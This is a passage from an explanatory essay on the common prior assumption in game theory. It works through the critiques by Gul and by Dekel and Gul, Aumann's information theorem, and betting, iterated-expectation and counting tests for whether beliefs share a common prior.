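Gul is right that nobody need ever have held the prior, but an economist can't always find a prior that fits the posteriors. If Ruth would give a modern watermark a probability of 1/2, rather than 1/3, when she didn't know whether the watermark was modern, no prior over the four states would produce all the posteriors. So the CPA restricts what Ruth and Paul can believe now. Bonanno and Nehring interpret the restriction as agreement on the aspects of the historians' beliefs that are common knowledge. Their interpretation answers Gul's complaint that we wouldn't know what we were accepting, but it doesn't explain why rational people should meet the restriction.

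### If the prior stage was real

The CPA is easier to understand if the prior stage really took place. For example, if two oil companies made forecasts for a field before surveying it, those forecasts either matched or didn't. But Gul calls this interpretation "distinctively non-Bayesian". Savage's theory doesn't require the companies to have the same forecast, or to know each other's. Hédoin explains that in Aumann's model a player's prior is the same in every state, so everybody knows it the way they know a truth of logic. But a company's forecast is a fact about that company, and its rivals may not know it.

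The states of a game also include the players' actions, so at a real prior stage Ann must assign probabilities to her own actions. This makes sense if there is a mediator. Before the mediator draws a card, Ann can assign probability 2/3 to swerving, because she plans to follow her instructions and two of the three cards tell her to swerve. In the four-box version of the game, she plans to drive on if the ball is in box 1 or 2, so she assigns probability 1/2 to driving on.

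But Aumann's theorem also covers cases in which a player's only information is her own action, as in his proof that every correlated equilibrium can arise from a common prior. Between the prior stage and her choice, Ann only has to make up her mind. If she says at the prior stage that she will swerve with probability 2/3, it is hard to see what she is unsure about. Savage's method would measure her probability by offering her bets, but she can make sure of winning any bet on her own action. If we add 10 to her payoff for driving on, she will drive on regardless of what she expects Bob to do. We would learn from her choice that she likes the reward, but not how likely she had thought she was to drive on.

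According to Hédoin, Gul objects that treating the prior stage as real seems to bring back the difficulties of the traditional interpretation of mixed strategies. Aumann had treated the probabilities of Ann's actions as other people's uncertainty about her. At a real prior stage, some of that uncertainty has to be Ann's own, and not only that of Aumann's outside observer. Dekel and Gul add that Ann might not know at this stage whether she is rational, and they think it very questionable that decision-makers ever go through such a stage.

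The objection is strongest when Ann's choice depends only on her own thinking. It is weak when her action depends on something she will learn, because she can then bet on that instead of on her action. A real prior stage therefore makes sense for an auction in which each company bids according to the result of its survey, but it is harder to make sense of one for two drivers who meet by chance.

### Artificial states

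Dekel and Gul draw a similar line between situations with a real prior stage and situations without one. In their main example of the first kind, two firms may each take one soil sample from a tract of land. Published experiments have established how likely the tract is to contain oil and how likely each sample result is for each amount of oil. The firms understand all this before sampling, so the prior stage in the model actually happened. An auction can also have a real prior stage if the bidders are drawn at random from a population whose tastes everybody knows.

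In the other kind of situation, people already have their beliefs, and an economist has to build the states from them. Mertens and Zamir's method produces a posterior for each player in each cell, but Dekel and Gul point out that it doesn't produce a prior. We also can't get one by asking about Ruth's preferences, as Savage would. Ruth knows that the watermark is modern, so she would never bet on state d. To find a positive prior for d, we would have to ask her what she would prefer if she didn't know the watermark was modern. Dekel and Gul find this conceptually problematic and contrary to Savage's aim of basing probabilities on behavior.

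They also question whether Aumann's main argument for the CPA applies here. If people with the same information must have the same probabilities, we should be able to ask what Ruth would think if she had Paul's information. At the true state, Paul knows that the state is a or c. The watermark is modern in both, but Ruth knows this only in a. So if she had exactly Paul's information, she would know that the watermark was modern without knowing whether she knew it. In Aumann's model, a player who knows something always knows that she knows it, so Ruth cannot have Paul's information.

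Aumann could answer by adding dates to the descriptions. State a would then mean that Ruth will notice the modern watermark when she examines the letter, and state c that she will miss it. Before she examines it, somebody could tell her that Paul has noticed a modern watermark, and she would be in his position. But this answer requires that Ruth and Paul learned what they know through some process, and that there was a time before either had begun it. The firms with the soil samples have such a process, but we would have to invent one for the historians.

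The lack of a prior stage also affects the theorems about trade. Milgrom and Stokey assume that traders start from an allocation that is Pareto-optimal under their prior beliefs. If nobody ever held those beliefs, it is unclear why this kind of efficiency should matter. Dekel and Gul also cite an example by Sugato Bhattacharyya and Lipman in which people with a common prior do trade, because their expected utilities at the prior stage are unbounded.

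A well-known puzzle about two envelopes shows how this can happen. Somebody chooses a number n from 0, 1, 2 and so on, with probability 1/3 × (2/3)ⁿ. They put 2ⁿ dollars in one envelope and twice as much in the other, then give one at random to Ann and the other to Bob. If Ann finds $8, the pair is either $4 and $8 or $8 and $16, and the smaller pair is more likely by 3 to 2. She expects Bob's envelope to contain 3/5 × $4 + 2/5 × $16 = $8.80, so she wants to swap. Her expected gain is also 10% for any other amount above $1, and if she finds $1, she knows that Bob has $2. The same is true of Bob, so it is common knowledge that both expect to gain from swapping. They have a common prior, but the averaging argument against agreeable bets fails because the average amount in an envelope is infinite.

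If the prior stage were real, we could object that nobody has enough money to fill these envelopes. But if the prior only represents Ann and Bob's present beliefs, each now expects a finite amount, and nobody ever expected an infinite one. We may reasonably assume that real people's expected utilities are bounded, but Dekel and Gul doubt that we may assume this about an artificial stage. They therefore think that no-trade theorems are doubtful in such situations for reasons beyond doubts about the CPA.

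Dekel and Gul accept some uses of constructed states. It makes sense to assume that rationality is common knowledge in the true state, because the other states then only describe what the players think about each other. The deletion of dominated actions in the last section needs only this assumption. Aumann's derivation of correlated equilibrium also needs the CPA, which assigns prior probabilities to the constructed states themselves.

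### Aumann's theorem about gaining information

In *Common Priors: A Reply to Gul* (1998), Aumann defends the CPA with another theorem. Hédoin describes the formal argument, which concerns how players' probabilities change as they gain information.

An information structure gives each player a partition of the states and a probability distribution for each of her cells. Aumann considers a family of such structures, all with the same states and players. The family must be closed under coarsening, which means that if we take any structure in it and merge some of the players' cells, the family also contains a structure with the resulting partitions. So for any situation in which people know certain things, the family includes the situations in which they know less. Aumann calls the family consistent if it meets two requirements:

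- **Same information:** if two players have the same cell in some structure, they have the same probabilities there.
- **Updating:** if the only difference between two structures is that one player has a finer partition in the second, her probabilities in each new cell are her old ones conditioned on that cell. The other players' probabilities stay the same.

If the family is consistent, the players have a common prior. The proof for Ann and Bob, assuming that every cell has a positive probability, goes like this:

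1. Take any structure in the family and merge all of Ann's cells into one and all of Bob's into one. The family also contains the resulting structure, in which neither player can rule out any state.
2. Ann and Bob now have the same cell, so by the same-information requirement they have the same probabilities. Call this distribution p.
3. Give Ann back her original partition. By the updating requirement, her probabilities in each cell are p conditioned on that cell, and Bob's are still p.
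4. Give Bob back his original partition. His probabilities in each cell are now p conditioned on that cell, and Ann's stay as they were.
5. The players now have their original partitions, and all their posteriors come from p. So p is a common prior.

With more players, we repeat the updating step once for each. For the four boxes, with the ball in box 1, the steps are:

| Stage | Ann's cell | Ann's probability for box 1 | Bob's cell | Bob's probability for box 1 |
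|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has looked | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1/4 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1/4 |
| Ann learns that the ball is on the left | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1/4 |
| Bob finds box 4 empty | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |

In this example somebody could have watched the stages happen, but Aumann argued that this isn't necessary. He thought the stage at which neither player has any information could be hypothetical, and that axiomatic arguments generally depend on "hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed". If he is right, the theorem applies to Ruth and Paul as well as to Ann and Bob, and Gul's two interpretations need not lead to different verdicts on the CPA.

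Aumann also addressed cases in which a prior stage did occur but the players had different priors. In Hédoin's account, he attributed the difference to information the players had received earlier, so in principle there must be a still earlier stage, possibly hypothetical, at which they had the same prior and knew it. If two oil companies start with different forecasts because they hired geologists from different schools, the earlier stage is before the geologists were trained. Aumann rejected the possibility that people simply have different priors and know this about each other, and saw "no evidence or even argument that such a situation is tenable". Hédoin finds this surprising, given his example of sports betting, and he thinks the remark makes sense only inside Aumann's model, where the axioms exclude such a situation.

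### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

Hédoin calls Aumann's defense "merely formal and even tautological". If only information can explain differences in probability, rational players have a common prior, which is what critics of the CPA deny. Hédoin thinks the theorem will hardly convince anyone who doesn't already accept its conclusion.

The proof supports his criticism. It uses the same-information requirement only in the second step, where neither player has any information and the requirement means that their priors are equal. Conversely, if everybody's posteriors come from one prior by conditioning, then any two players with the same cell have the same posterior, so the requirement holds. The requirement and the CPA are therefore equivalent for players who update by conditioning.

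One possible answer is that this is true of every valid proof, because the premises already contain the conclusion. A proof is useful when its premises are easier to accept than its conclusion. Few people find Pythagoras's theorem obvious, but a series of steps that are each obvious can persuade them of it. Savage's theorem is useful in the same way, because his axioms don't mention the numerical probabilities that follow from them.

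Aumann's same-information requirement has one advantage over the CPA. We can test it on familiar cases, because it applies to any two people with the same information, not only to people with none. For example, two doctors with the same training who look at the same scan should give similar probabilities. If we accepted the requirement because of such cases, the theorem would imply that the probabilities of people with different information must also come from a single prior.

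But the familiar cases don't seem to support the full requirement. When we get a second opinion, we expect the doctors' opinions to be close but not identical. Someone who thinks it reasonable for the suspicious Bob to favor box 1 will also think it reasonable for him to keep disagreeing with Ann after both have learned that the ball is on the left. Such a person has no more reason to accept the requirement than to accept a common prior. The premise is also much closer to the conclusion than in Savage's theorem, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will quickly reject the premise.

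So Aumann's theorem is better as an explanation of the CPA than as an argument for it. Gul complained that without a prior stage we wouldn't know what we were accepting. Aumann can reply that we would be accepting a claim about how people's probabilities would change if they had more or less information. Hédoin suggests that the most charitable reading of this reply is that economists have made a methodological commitment to explain behavior by differences in information. He objects that this has nothing to do with Bayesianism, and it also takes away much of the model's substance. Aumann and Adam Brandenburger wrote in 1995 that such a model is "merely a language for discussing the situation". If so, the players' common knowledge of the prior comes from the language, and Hédoin concludes that priors don't correspond to anything the players believe.

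### Can we reason from situations that never occurred?

Aumann is right that we can learn from imaginary situations. Savage's theory requires a person to rank a huge number of acts that nobody will ever offer her, such as one that pays a thousand dollars if a particular egg is good. This usually causes no trouble, because she can consult the beliefs and desires she already has. But Aumann's theorem depends on what she would think without some of her beliefs.

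People can sometimes work out what they would believe without some of the information they have. A judge who tells jurors to disregard a confession is asking them to reason as if they had never heard it, and historians try to work out what people in 1913 should have expected of the following year. This may be difficult, but it makes sense. The jurors can set the confession aside because they still have the rest of the evidence and their general knowledge of the world.

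Gilboa imagines the players at the stage where Aumann's proof begins as "empty shells", whose model of the world is all form and no content until they receive information. It would be odd for two empty shells to have different priors, since nothing in an empty model could explain the difference. But Gilboa points out that identical priors don't follow from an empty model either. He also doubts that any particular prior could be free of content, even for a single shell. The car example in the fourth section raised the same problem, since a prior over the car's time and a prior over its speed seemed equally natural.

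Aumann could avoid the empty shells with a slightly different proof. Suppose Ann and Bob each give all four boxes a positive probability and update by conditioning. Suppose also that they would agree on the probabilities if both learned only that the ball was in box 1 or 2, and likewise for boxes 2 and 3 and for boxes 3 and 4. The first agreement means that their priors have the same ratio between boxes 1 and 2, and the other two do the same for boxes 2 and 3 and boxes 3 and 4. Since the four probabilities in each prior add up to 1, the two priors are equal. The proof only assumes agreement when Ann and Bob know that the ball is in one of two boxes, so we never have to ask what they would think if they knew nothing.

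This makes the same-information requirement more plausible for a ball in a box, where we understand what it would be like to learn each of these things. It helps less with Ruth and Paul, because the argument requires them to agree if both knew only that the state was a or c. As Dekel and Gul observed, Ruth can't be in that position unless we invent a time before she examined the letter.

In games, the players' own actions raise a further problem. If the prior only records Ann's present beliefs, she needs no opinion about whether she will swerve, since she has already decided. But Aumann's theorem depends on what she would think if she had less information, and in the coarser information structures her cell contains both states where she swerves and states where she drives on. She then has to assign a probability to her own choice, so Gul's objection to a real prior stage also applies to an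 imaginary one.

Aumann could ask instead what an outside observer with only Ann's information would think at each stage. An observer can be unsure about Ann's choice without paradox, just as Harsanyi's observer could be unsure which firms the lottery would draw. But the theorem would then show only that observers with the same information have a common prior. To apply it to the players, we would need to assume that Ann, once she has decided what to do, thinks about Bob exactly as a well-informed observer would. If she has her own way of judging other drivers, the theorem gives her no reason to replace it with the observer's.

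## Can a common prior be read off people's present beliefs?

Gul objected that if nobody ever held the prior, we don't know what we are accepting when we accept the common prior assumption (CPA). We could answer him by finding a condition on people's present beliefs that holds exactly when those beliefs could have come from a common prior. Economists have found several such conditions, and the best known is about betting.

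### Gul's example

Bonanno and Nehring discuss an example of Gul's in which two people's beliefs cannot have come from a common prior. Ann knows whether it is raining, and Bob doesn't. Bob's probability for rain is either 0.4 or 0.5, and Ann thinks these equally likely whether or not it is raining. All this is common knowledge. The model has four states. Ann's cells are {t, b} and {c, d}, and Bob's are {t, c} and {b, d}. The table gives the probability that each person assigns to a state when it is the true one, and the value of a ticket used below.

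| State | Weather | Ann's probability | Bob's probability | Ticket pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | rain | 0.5 | 0.4 | $0 |
| b | rain | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.22 |
| c | dry | 0.5 | 0.6 | $0.20 |
| d | dry | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.02 |

Suppose a single prior p fits these beliefs. Ann's posteriors require p(t) = p(b) and p(c) = p(d). Bob's require p(b) = p(d) and p(c) = 1.5 × p(t). The first three equations make all four states equally likely, which contradicts the fourth.

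Aumann's 1976 theorem doesn't reveal this conflict, because it concerns events for which both people's probabilities are common knowledge, and here the only such events are trivial. For example, Ann always gives {t, d} a probability of 1/2, but Bob's probability for it is sometimes 0.4 and sometimes 0.5.

Ann and Bob do disagree openly about what the ticket is worth. If it is raining, Ann expects it to pay (0 + 0.22)/2 = $0.11, and if it is dry, she expects (0.20 + 0.02)/2 = $0.11. Bob expects 0.6 × 0.20 = $0.12 in one of his cells and (0.22 + 0.02)/2 = $0.12 in the other. Each expectation is the same in every state, so both are common knowledge. If Ann owns the ticket and sells it to Bob for $0.115, each expects to gain half a cent, and each knows the other does too.

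### When is there an agreeable bet?

The sale is an agreeable bet, since both openly expect to gain from it. As we saw in the second section, people with a common prior have no such bets. If there are finitely many states, the converse also holds, so people who have no agreeable bet have beliefs that could have come from a common prior.

Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, gives a short proof. For two people it goes like this:

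1. The priors that could have produced Ann's posteriors are exactly the weighted averages of those posteriors, with any weights we like on her cells. The same is true of Bob.
2. Each person's set of possible priors is therefore convex, which means that an average of two members is also a member. There is a common prior exactly when the two sets have a member in common.
3. If they have none, a flat surface separates them. In other words, there is some quantity, with a value in each state, and some number k, such that the quantity's expected value is below k under all of Ann's priors and above k under all of Bob's.
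4. Ann's posterior in any cell is itself one of her possible priors, since we can put all the weight on that cell. So her expectation is below k in every cell, and Bob's is above k in every cell. Both will welcome a sale at the price k.

We can picture this for Gul's example with a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces, that has one state at each corner. Every probability distribution over the states is a point in it. Ann's possible priors form a line from the midpoint of the edge between t and b to the midpoint of the edge between c and d. Bob's form a line from the midpoint of the edge between b and d to a point on the edge between t and c. If Bob's 0.4 were 0.5, that point would also be a midpoint, and the lines would cross at the center, where each state has a probability of 1/4. With 0.4, the lines narrowly miss each other, and the ticket's values define a plane that separates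 them.

Three people's beliefs can rule out a common prior even if any two of them could share one. Suppose a ball is in one of three boxes. Ann looks in box 1, Bob in box 2 and Carol in box 3. If Ann doesn't find the ball, she thinks box 2 is twice as likely as box 3. If Bob doesn't find it, he thinks box 3 is twice as likely as box 1, and if Carol doesn't, she thinks box 1 is twice as likely as box 2. Any two of them could have a common prior. Ann and Bob, for instance, could both have started with probabilities of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7 for boxes 1, 2 and 3. But no prior fits all three people, because box 1 would have to be twice as likely as box 2, box 2 twice as likely as box 3, and box 3 twice as likely as box 1.

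So no two of them have an agreeable bet, but the three together do. Bob pays $3 if the ball is in box 1, Carol pays $3 if it is in box 2, and Ann pays $3 if it is in box 3. Whoever found the ball is certain to get $1, and the remaining person gets $2. Each person who did not find the ball expects to gain 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents. Samet covers such cases by treating a list of priors, one for each person, as a single point. He then separates the set of all such lists from the set of lists in which everybody has the same prior.

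Morris recalls that he first proved the equivalence in his 1991 thesis and that it ended up somewhat buried in an appendix to his 1994 paper. He had in mind people who had actually held priors, and took the result to show that different priors don't always lead to trade. Yossi Feinberg, who wanted to describe a common prior using only people's present beliefs, found the same result independently in his 1996 dissertation. His *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors* (2000) even states the condition without mentioning states of the world.

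The equivalence depends on what people can bet on. Gul's ticket pays different amounts in t and b, though it is raining in both, so somebody has to find out what Bob thinks to settle the bet. If Ann and Bob could bet only on the weather, they would have no agreeable bet, because Ann always knows which side will win. Morris shows that when each person's payments can depend on the facts and on his own beliefs, but not on other people's, the absence of trade implies something weaker than a common prior. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) gives a condition on what can be verified that rules out openly agreed trade whatever priors people have. Two people who never bet with each other may therefore have very different priors.

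### What must people agree about?

Bonanno and Nehring interpret a common prior as agreement on the commonly known aspects of people's beliefs, which depends on what counts as an aspect. If Bob has seen how a coin landed and Ann hasn't, it is common knowledge that he is sure of the result and she isn't, but they don't disagree about anything. Bonanno and Nehring therefore define an aspect as a rule that gives each possible belief a value, such that if two beliefs have the same value, so does any average of them. The probability of an event is an aspect, and so are the expected value of a ticket and the best choice in a given decision. How sure someone is doesn't qualify, because a person sure of heads and a person sure of tails are equally sure, but the average of their beliefs is uncertain.

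Two people have Comprehensive Agreement when there is no aspect of their beliefs on which they openly differ. Provably, this holds exactly when their beliefs could have come from a common prior. To check, we need only look for a quantity that one person openly expects to be positive and the other openly expects to be negative. This is the same as looking for an agreeable bet, one that both people openly expect to gain from.

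The prior in this theorem may be strange, because Bonanno and Nehring allow people to have false beliefs. In their example from the last section, two people disagree about how to spell Harsanyi's name, but one of them thinks they agree. Their disagreement therefore isn't common belief, so they have Comprehensive Agreement. The prior that fits their beliefs gives the wrong spelling a probability of 1 and the actual state a probability of 0.

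Aumann's theorem on correlated equilibrium needs a prior that gives the actual state a positive probability. Bonanno and Nehring show that the prior does so if, in addition, nobody has a false belief and it is common belief that nobody does. If people's rationality is also common belief, the actions they take have a positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. This version of Aumann's conclusion concerns only what the players do in the actual state, so it avoids an average payoff that neither driver expects. But a person can have false beliefs without being irrational, and Bonanno and Nehring accept that rationality alone doesn't seem to justify these extra conditions.

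Their interpretation also works less well for three or more people. Ann, Bob and Carol have Comprehensive Agreement in every pair but no common prior. To rule out cases like theirs, we must require that no bet among all three is agreeable. Each person then evaluates their own payments, so we are no longer comparing opinions about the same thing. Bonanno and Nehring doubt that we can make sense of this requirement without a prior stage.

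### Expectations about expectations

Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, gives a different test, which also shows what the prior's numbers mean. In the example of the historians Ruth and Paul, each either knows that the letter's watermark is modern or gives this a probability of 1/3. The test starts with Ruth's probability that it is modern, then takes Paul's expectation of her probability, then her expectation of his expectation, and so on.

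| Quantity | If this person knows that the watermark is modern | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's probability | 1 | 0.333 |
| Paul's expectation of Ruth's probability | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| Ruth's expectation of that | 0.611 | 0.593 |
| Paul's expectation of that | 0.602 | 0.599 |

The numbers approach 0.6, the probability of a modern watermark under the prior we found for Ruth and Paul in the last section. Samet proves that in finite models such a sequence always approaches some number, and that this number is common knowledge. We may start with either person, and with more than two people we may use any order in which everyone keeps reappearing. A common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity we might choose, all these orders lead to the same number. That number is then the quantity's expected value under the prior. *Iterated Expectations, Compact Spaces, and Common Priors* (Hellman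 2009) extends the test to some infinite models.

In Gul's example the order matters. Ann's probability for {t, d} is always 0.5, so a sequence that starts with her stays at 0.5. Bob's probability is 0.4 or 0.5, and Ann always thinks these equally likely. A sequence that starts with him therefore moves to 0.45 and stays there.

Samet's result partly answers the complaint that the prior doesn't describe anybody's opinion. Both historians are certain that the watermark is modern, so neither gives it a 0.6 probability of being modern. But if we take Ruth's expectation of Paul's expectation of her own expectation, and so on, the values approach 0.6. We could work this out without imagining a time before she examined the letter.

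### How much can we find out by asking?

In practice, we could ask Ruth and Paul about only a few levels of belief. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman 2003) shows how little we would learn about whether they had a common prior. In Lipman's example, Ann owns an asset worth either $1 or $2. She gives $1 a probability of 2/3, so she expects it to be worth $1.33. Bob gives $1 a probability of 1/3, so he expects $1.67. Both would welcome a sale at $1.50, and all this is common knowledge, so they can't have a common prior.

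Lipman then constructs people who do have a common prior and whose beliefs match Ann's and Bob's up to any level we choose. To match two levels, we need eight equally likely states. The asset is worth $1 in the states L1 to L4 and $2 in the states H1 to H4.

| Ann's cell | Ann's probability for $1 | Bob's cell | Bob's probability for $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2, H1 | 2/3 | L1, H1, H2 | 1/3 |
| L3, L4, H2 | 2/3 | L2, H3, H4 | 1/3 |
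| H3, H4 | 0 | L3, L4 | 1 |

If the true state is L1, Ann's probability is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, as before. Ann thinks the state may be L1, L2 or H1, and Bob's probability is 1/3 in all of these, so she is certain of his probability. For the same reason, he is certain of hers. Each knows that both expect to gain from a sale. The difference appears only at the third level. Ann can't rule out L2. In L2, Bob couldn't rule out H3, and in H3 Ann would know that the asset was worth $2. Matching three levels takes sixteen states, and each further level doubles the number.

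Finitely many levels of belief can rule out a common prior only if people disagree about what is possible, as when Ann is certain that the asset is worth $1 and also certain that Bob has ruled this out. In the example, Lipman replaces a difference in priors with a difference in information. He concludes that giving up the CPA is almost the same as giving up the assumption that certain facts are common knowledge. So no questionnaire could show that Ann and Bob lack a common prior in this way, though a public sale might, if it made their expectations common knowledge.

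If there are infinitely many states, Lipman's *Finite order implications of common priors in infinite models* (2010) adds, roughly, the requirement that people's probabilities for remote states shrink toward zero at the same rate.

His result also implies that any beliefs are arbitrarily close to beliefs with a common prior, if we compare them level by level and give little weight to remote levels. But Lipman warns against concluding that different priors don't matter, because people whose beliefs are close in this sense may behave very differently. In his original example, Ann and Bob would openly agree to sell the asset, but in the version with eight states, Ann has to consider what she can infer from Bob's willingness to buy, as Milgrom and Stokey's traders did.

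### How rare are common priors?

If we hold people's information fixed and vary only their posteriors, common priors are usually rare, as we saw in the sixth section. We can see why by trying to construct one. Each person's posterior in a cell fixes the ratios between the prior probabilities of the states in that cell. Suppose there are four states, Ann's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Bob's are {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. We can assign any positive number to state 1. Ann's posterior then determines the number for state 2, Bob's determines state 3, and Ann's determines state 4. Dividing these numbers by their total gives a common prior. This works whatever posteriors Ann and Bob have, because we never return to a state that already has a number.

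In Gul's example, the chain of posteriors leads back to t. If we start with 1 for t, Ann's posterior gives 1 for b, Bob's gives 1 for d, and Ann's gives 1 for c. Bob's other posterior then gives 2/3 for t instead of 1. Beliefs have a common prior only if every such loop brings us back to the number we started with, so these beliefs have none.

Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, turn this into a counting test. Suppose two people's overlapping cells connect all the states. Together they then have at most one more cell than there are states. If they have exactly that many, as with the four boxes and five cells, every possible set of posteriors has a common prior. If they have fewer, a common prior is a coincidence that an arbitrarily small change in beliefs can destroy, whereas beliefs that lack one will still lack one after any small enough change. Gul's example has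 four states and four cells, one too few to guarantee a common prior.

In the models that economists use most, the shortfall is much larger. If each of two bidders can get any of ten survey results, there are 100 pairs of results but only 20 cells, and we would need 101. Hellman and Samet note that models of this kind can't pass the test except in trivial cases. So the CPA restricts beliefs severely in an auction model, but not at all in a model where the cells never form a loop.

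This is consistent with Lipman's result because he lets the modeler add states in which people have different information, while Hellman and Samet keep the information fixed. The rarity of common priors also doesn't make the CPA false. Very few sets of three lengths form a right-angled triangle, but houses contain many such triangles because builders make them on purpose. Two bidders' beliefs may likewise have a common prior, or nearly have one, because the bidders learned the same geology from the same textbooks. Where we know of no such process, the counting result gives us no reason to expect a common prior.

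### Infinitely many states

The set of states that we build from people's belief hierarchies can be infinite, so it matters whether the equivalence between common priors and the absence of agreeable bets holds in infinite models. Feinberg proved the equivalence for models that satisfy a technical condition called compactness, and gave an example where the equivalence fails without compactness.

In his example the states are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Ann's cells are {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, and Bob's are {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on. Each person considers the two states in a cell equally likely, with one exception. In the cells {1, 2}, {5, 6}, {13, 14} and so on, which are spaced ever farther apart, Ann thinks the lower state is twice as likely as the higher. If a prior gives states 0 and 1 one unit each, it must give half a unit to each of the next four states, a quarter of a unit to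 each of the next eight, and so on. Each group totals two units and there are infinitely many groups, so the total is infinite and there is no common prior.

But if the stakes have any limit, there is no agreeable bet either. Suppose Ann receives $1 in state 0. Bob must expect to gain in {0, 1}, so Ann must pay him more than $1 in state 1. She must expect to gain in {1, 2}, where she thinks state 1 twice as likely as state 2, so she must receive more than $2 in state 2. The payments at least double again at each of Ann's exceptional cells, so they eventually exceed any limit.

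In *Charges and Bets*, Hellman and Pintér restore the equivalence by allowing a wider class of priors. The probabilities in these priors have to add up for any finite number of events, but not for infinitely many, so a prior could give every single state a probability of 0 and still give all of them together a probability of 1. They stress that nobody need have held such a prior or updated from it. This is reasonable if the prior only indicates that people's beliefs fit together, but it makes the prior even less like an opinion.

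Hellman and Pintér (2026), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, argue that we should stop equating consistent beliefs with having a common prior. Under their stricter test, beliefs fail if there is a bet from which nobody ever expects to lose and somebody sometimes expects to gain. In finite models, people's beliefs pass this test exactly when they have a common prior that gives every cell a positive probability.

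For infinite models, Hellman and Pintér compare two cases, each with a separate copy of the chain 0, 1, 2, 3, … for every number between 0 and 1. In one case, Ann and Bob have the beliefs from Feinberg's example. In the other, each of them considers the states in every cell equally likely. Both cases have exactly one common prior, and it is the same one. Yet only the case with equal probabilities allows a bet of the forbidden kind. In that bet, Ann receives $1 in every even state of one chain and pays $1 in every odd state. She gains in state 0, and in every other cell both expect to break even.

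The shared prior doesn't distinguish the cases because it gives each chain probability zero, and the bet takes place within one chain. Hellman and Pintér therefore prefer to speak of consistent beliefs rather than a common prior. Their examples support Gul's suspicion that we shouldn't take the prior too seriously as an object, but also suggest we can define consistency without it.

### An observer who takes the players' bets

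All these conditions refer to beliefs, which nobody can see. Nau and McCardle wanted to define rational play only by what players visibly do. They use the observer from the third section, who can profit without risk from any outcome that no correlated equilibrium allows.

Aumann's zero-sum game from the sixth section shows how this works. If Ann chooses middle or bottom, the observer offers her the difference between what her action pays and what top would have paid. Ann must think this worth having, since she preferred her action to top. The observer makes Bob the same kind of offer if he chooses middle or right, with left as the alternative. The observer's total profit depends on their actions:

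| | Bob: left | Bob: middle or right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: top** | 0 | 1 |
| **Ann: middle or bottom** | 3 | 4 |

The observer profits from every outcome except top and left, where she breaks even. In the subjective correlated equilibrium in the sixth section, Ann and Bob each expected to gain 1 from her offer, because each expected 3 from following their part and 2 from the alternative. Together they would pay her 4 every time.

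Nau and McCardle distinguish three standards of behavior. A player who avoids gambles on which he alone would be certain to lose chooses an action that is a best reply to some belief. If it is common knowledge that every player avoids such gambles, the players choose rationalizable actions. They must act as if they had a common prior only if they also avoid gambles on which the group would be certain to lose. This last standard therefore plays the same role as the common prior assumption in Aumann's theorem.

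This route has two advantages over Aumann's. It derives the common prior instead of assuming it, and it doesn't require the players to hold precise probabilities or know which correlated equilibrium they are in, so long as the outcome has a positive probability in one of them. Nau and McCardle's proof uses the same kind of mathematics as Samet's. For any outcome, either the observer has a set of gambles that never loses and makes a profit at that outcome, or some correlated equilibrium gives the outcome a positive probability.

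The probabilities we infer from bets may not be anybody's beliefs, though. Suppose Ann and Bob both give a flood a probability of 10%, but Ann lives by the river, and an extra dollar would be worth three times as much to her after a flood. She will bet as if the probability were (0.1 × 3)/(0.1 × 3 + 0.9) = 25%. She and Bob therefore have an agreeable bet, a form of insurance, even though they agree about the flood. The equivalence between having a common prior and having no agreeable bets holds for people who care only about their expected gain in money. *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games* extends Nau and McCardle's argument to risk-averse players by reinterpreting the common prior. The observer then needs to know only which small gambles the players will accept, not their true probabilities. This helps game theory, but it separates the prior further from the opinions that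 the Harsanyi doctrine is about.

### Does this justify the assumption?

At least for two people and finitely many states, we can state the CPA without a prior stage, as the claim that no ticket has openly different expected values for them.

Rational people need not meet this condition, even if they learn from each other. Suppose Ann, who values the ticket at $0.11, finds out that Bob values it at $0.12. He values it at $0.12 in all four states, so she learns nothing from this about which state is true. The same goes for any difference that is common knowledge. Ann could have a reason to move toward Bob only if she thought his way of assigning probabilities might be better than hers, which takes us back to the arguments for the Harsanyi doctrine.

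A stronger reason would be that people who disagree openly are sure to lose money. This reason is a good one when Bonanno and Nehring apply their condition to one person at different dates. If Ann values a ticket at $0.11 today and knows that she will value it at $0.12 tomorrow, she will sell it to a dealer today for a little more than $0.11 and buy it back tomorrow for a little less than $0.12. As long as the second price is higher than the first, she is certain to end up with the same ticket and less money. But when Ann sells a ticket to Bob, neither of them is sure to lose, which was also the difficulty with Nau and McCardle's argument in the third section.

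We might still use the equivalence as evidence. If rational people rarely had agreeable bets, we might infer that their beliefs nearly have a common prior. But Ann and Bob might avoid betting because they dislike risk, because nobody could verify what Bob thought about the weather, or because each suspects that the other knows something. The betting we do observe is just as hard to interpret, as we saw with racegoers and share traders. Only an agreeable bet would count as evidence against a common prior. An open wager between two forecasters who have published their probabilities and explained their reasoning comes close to being one.
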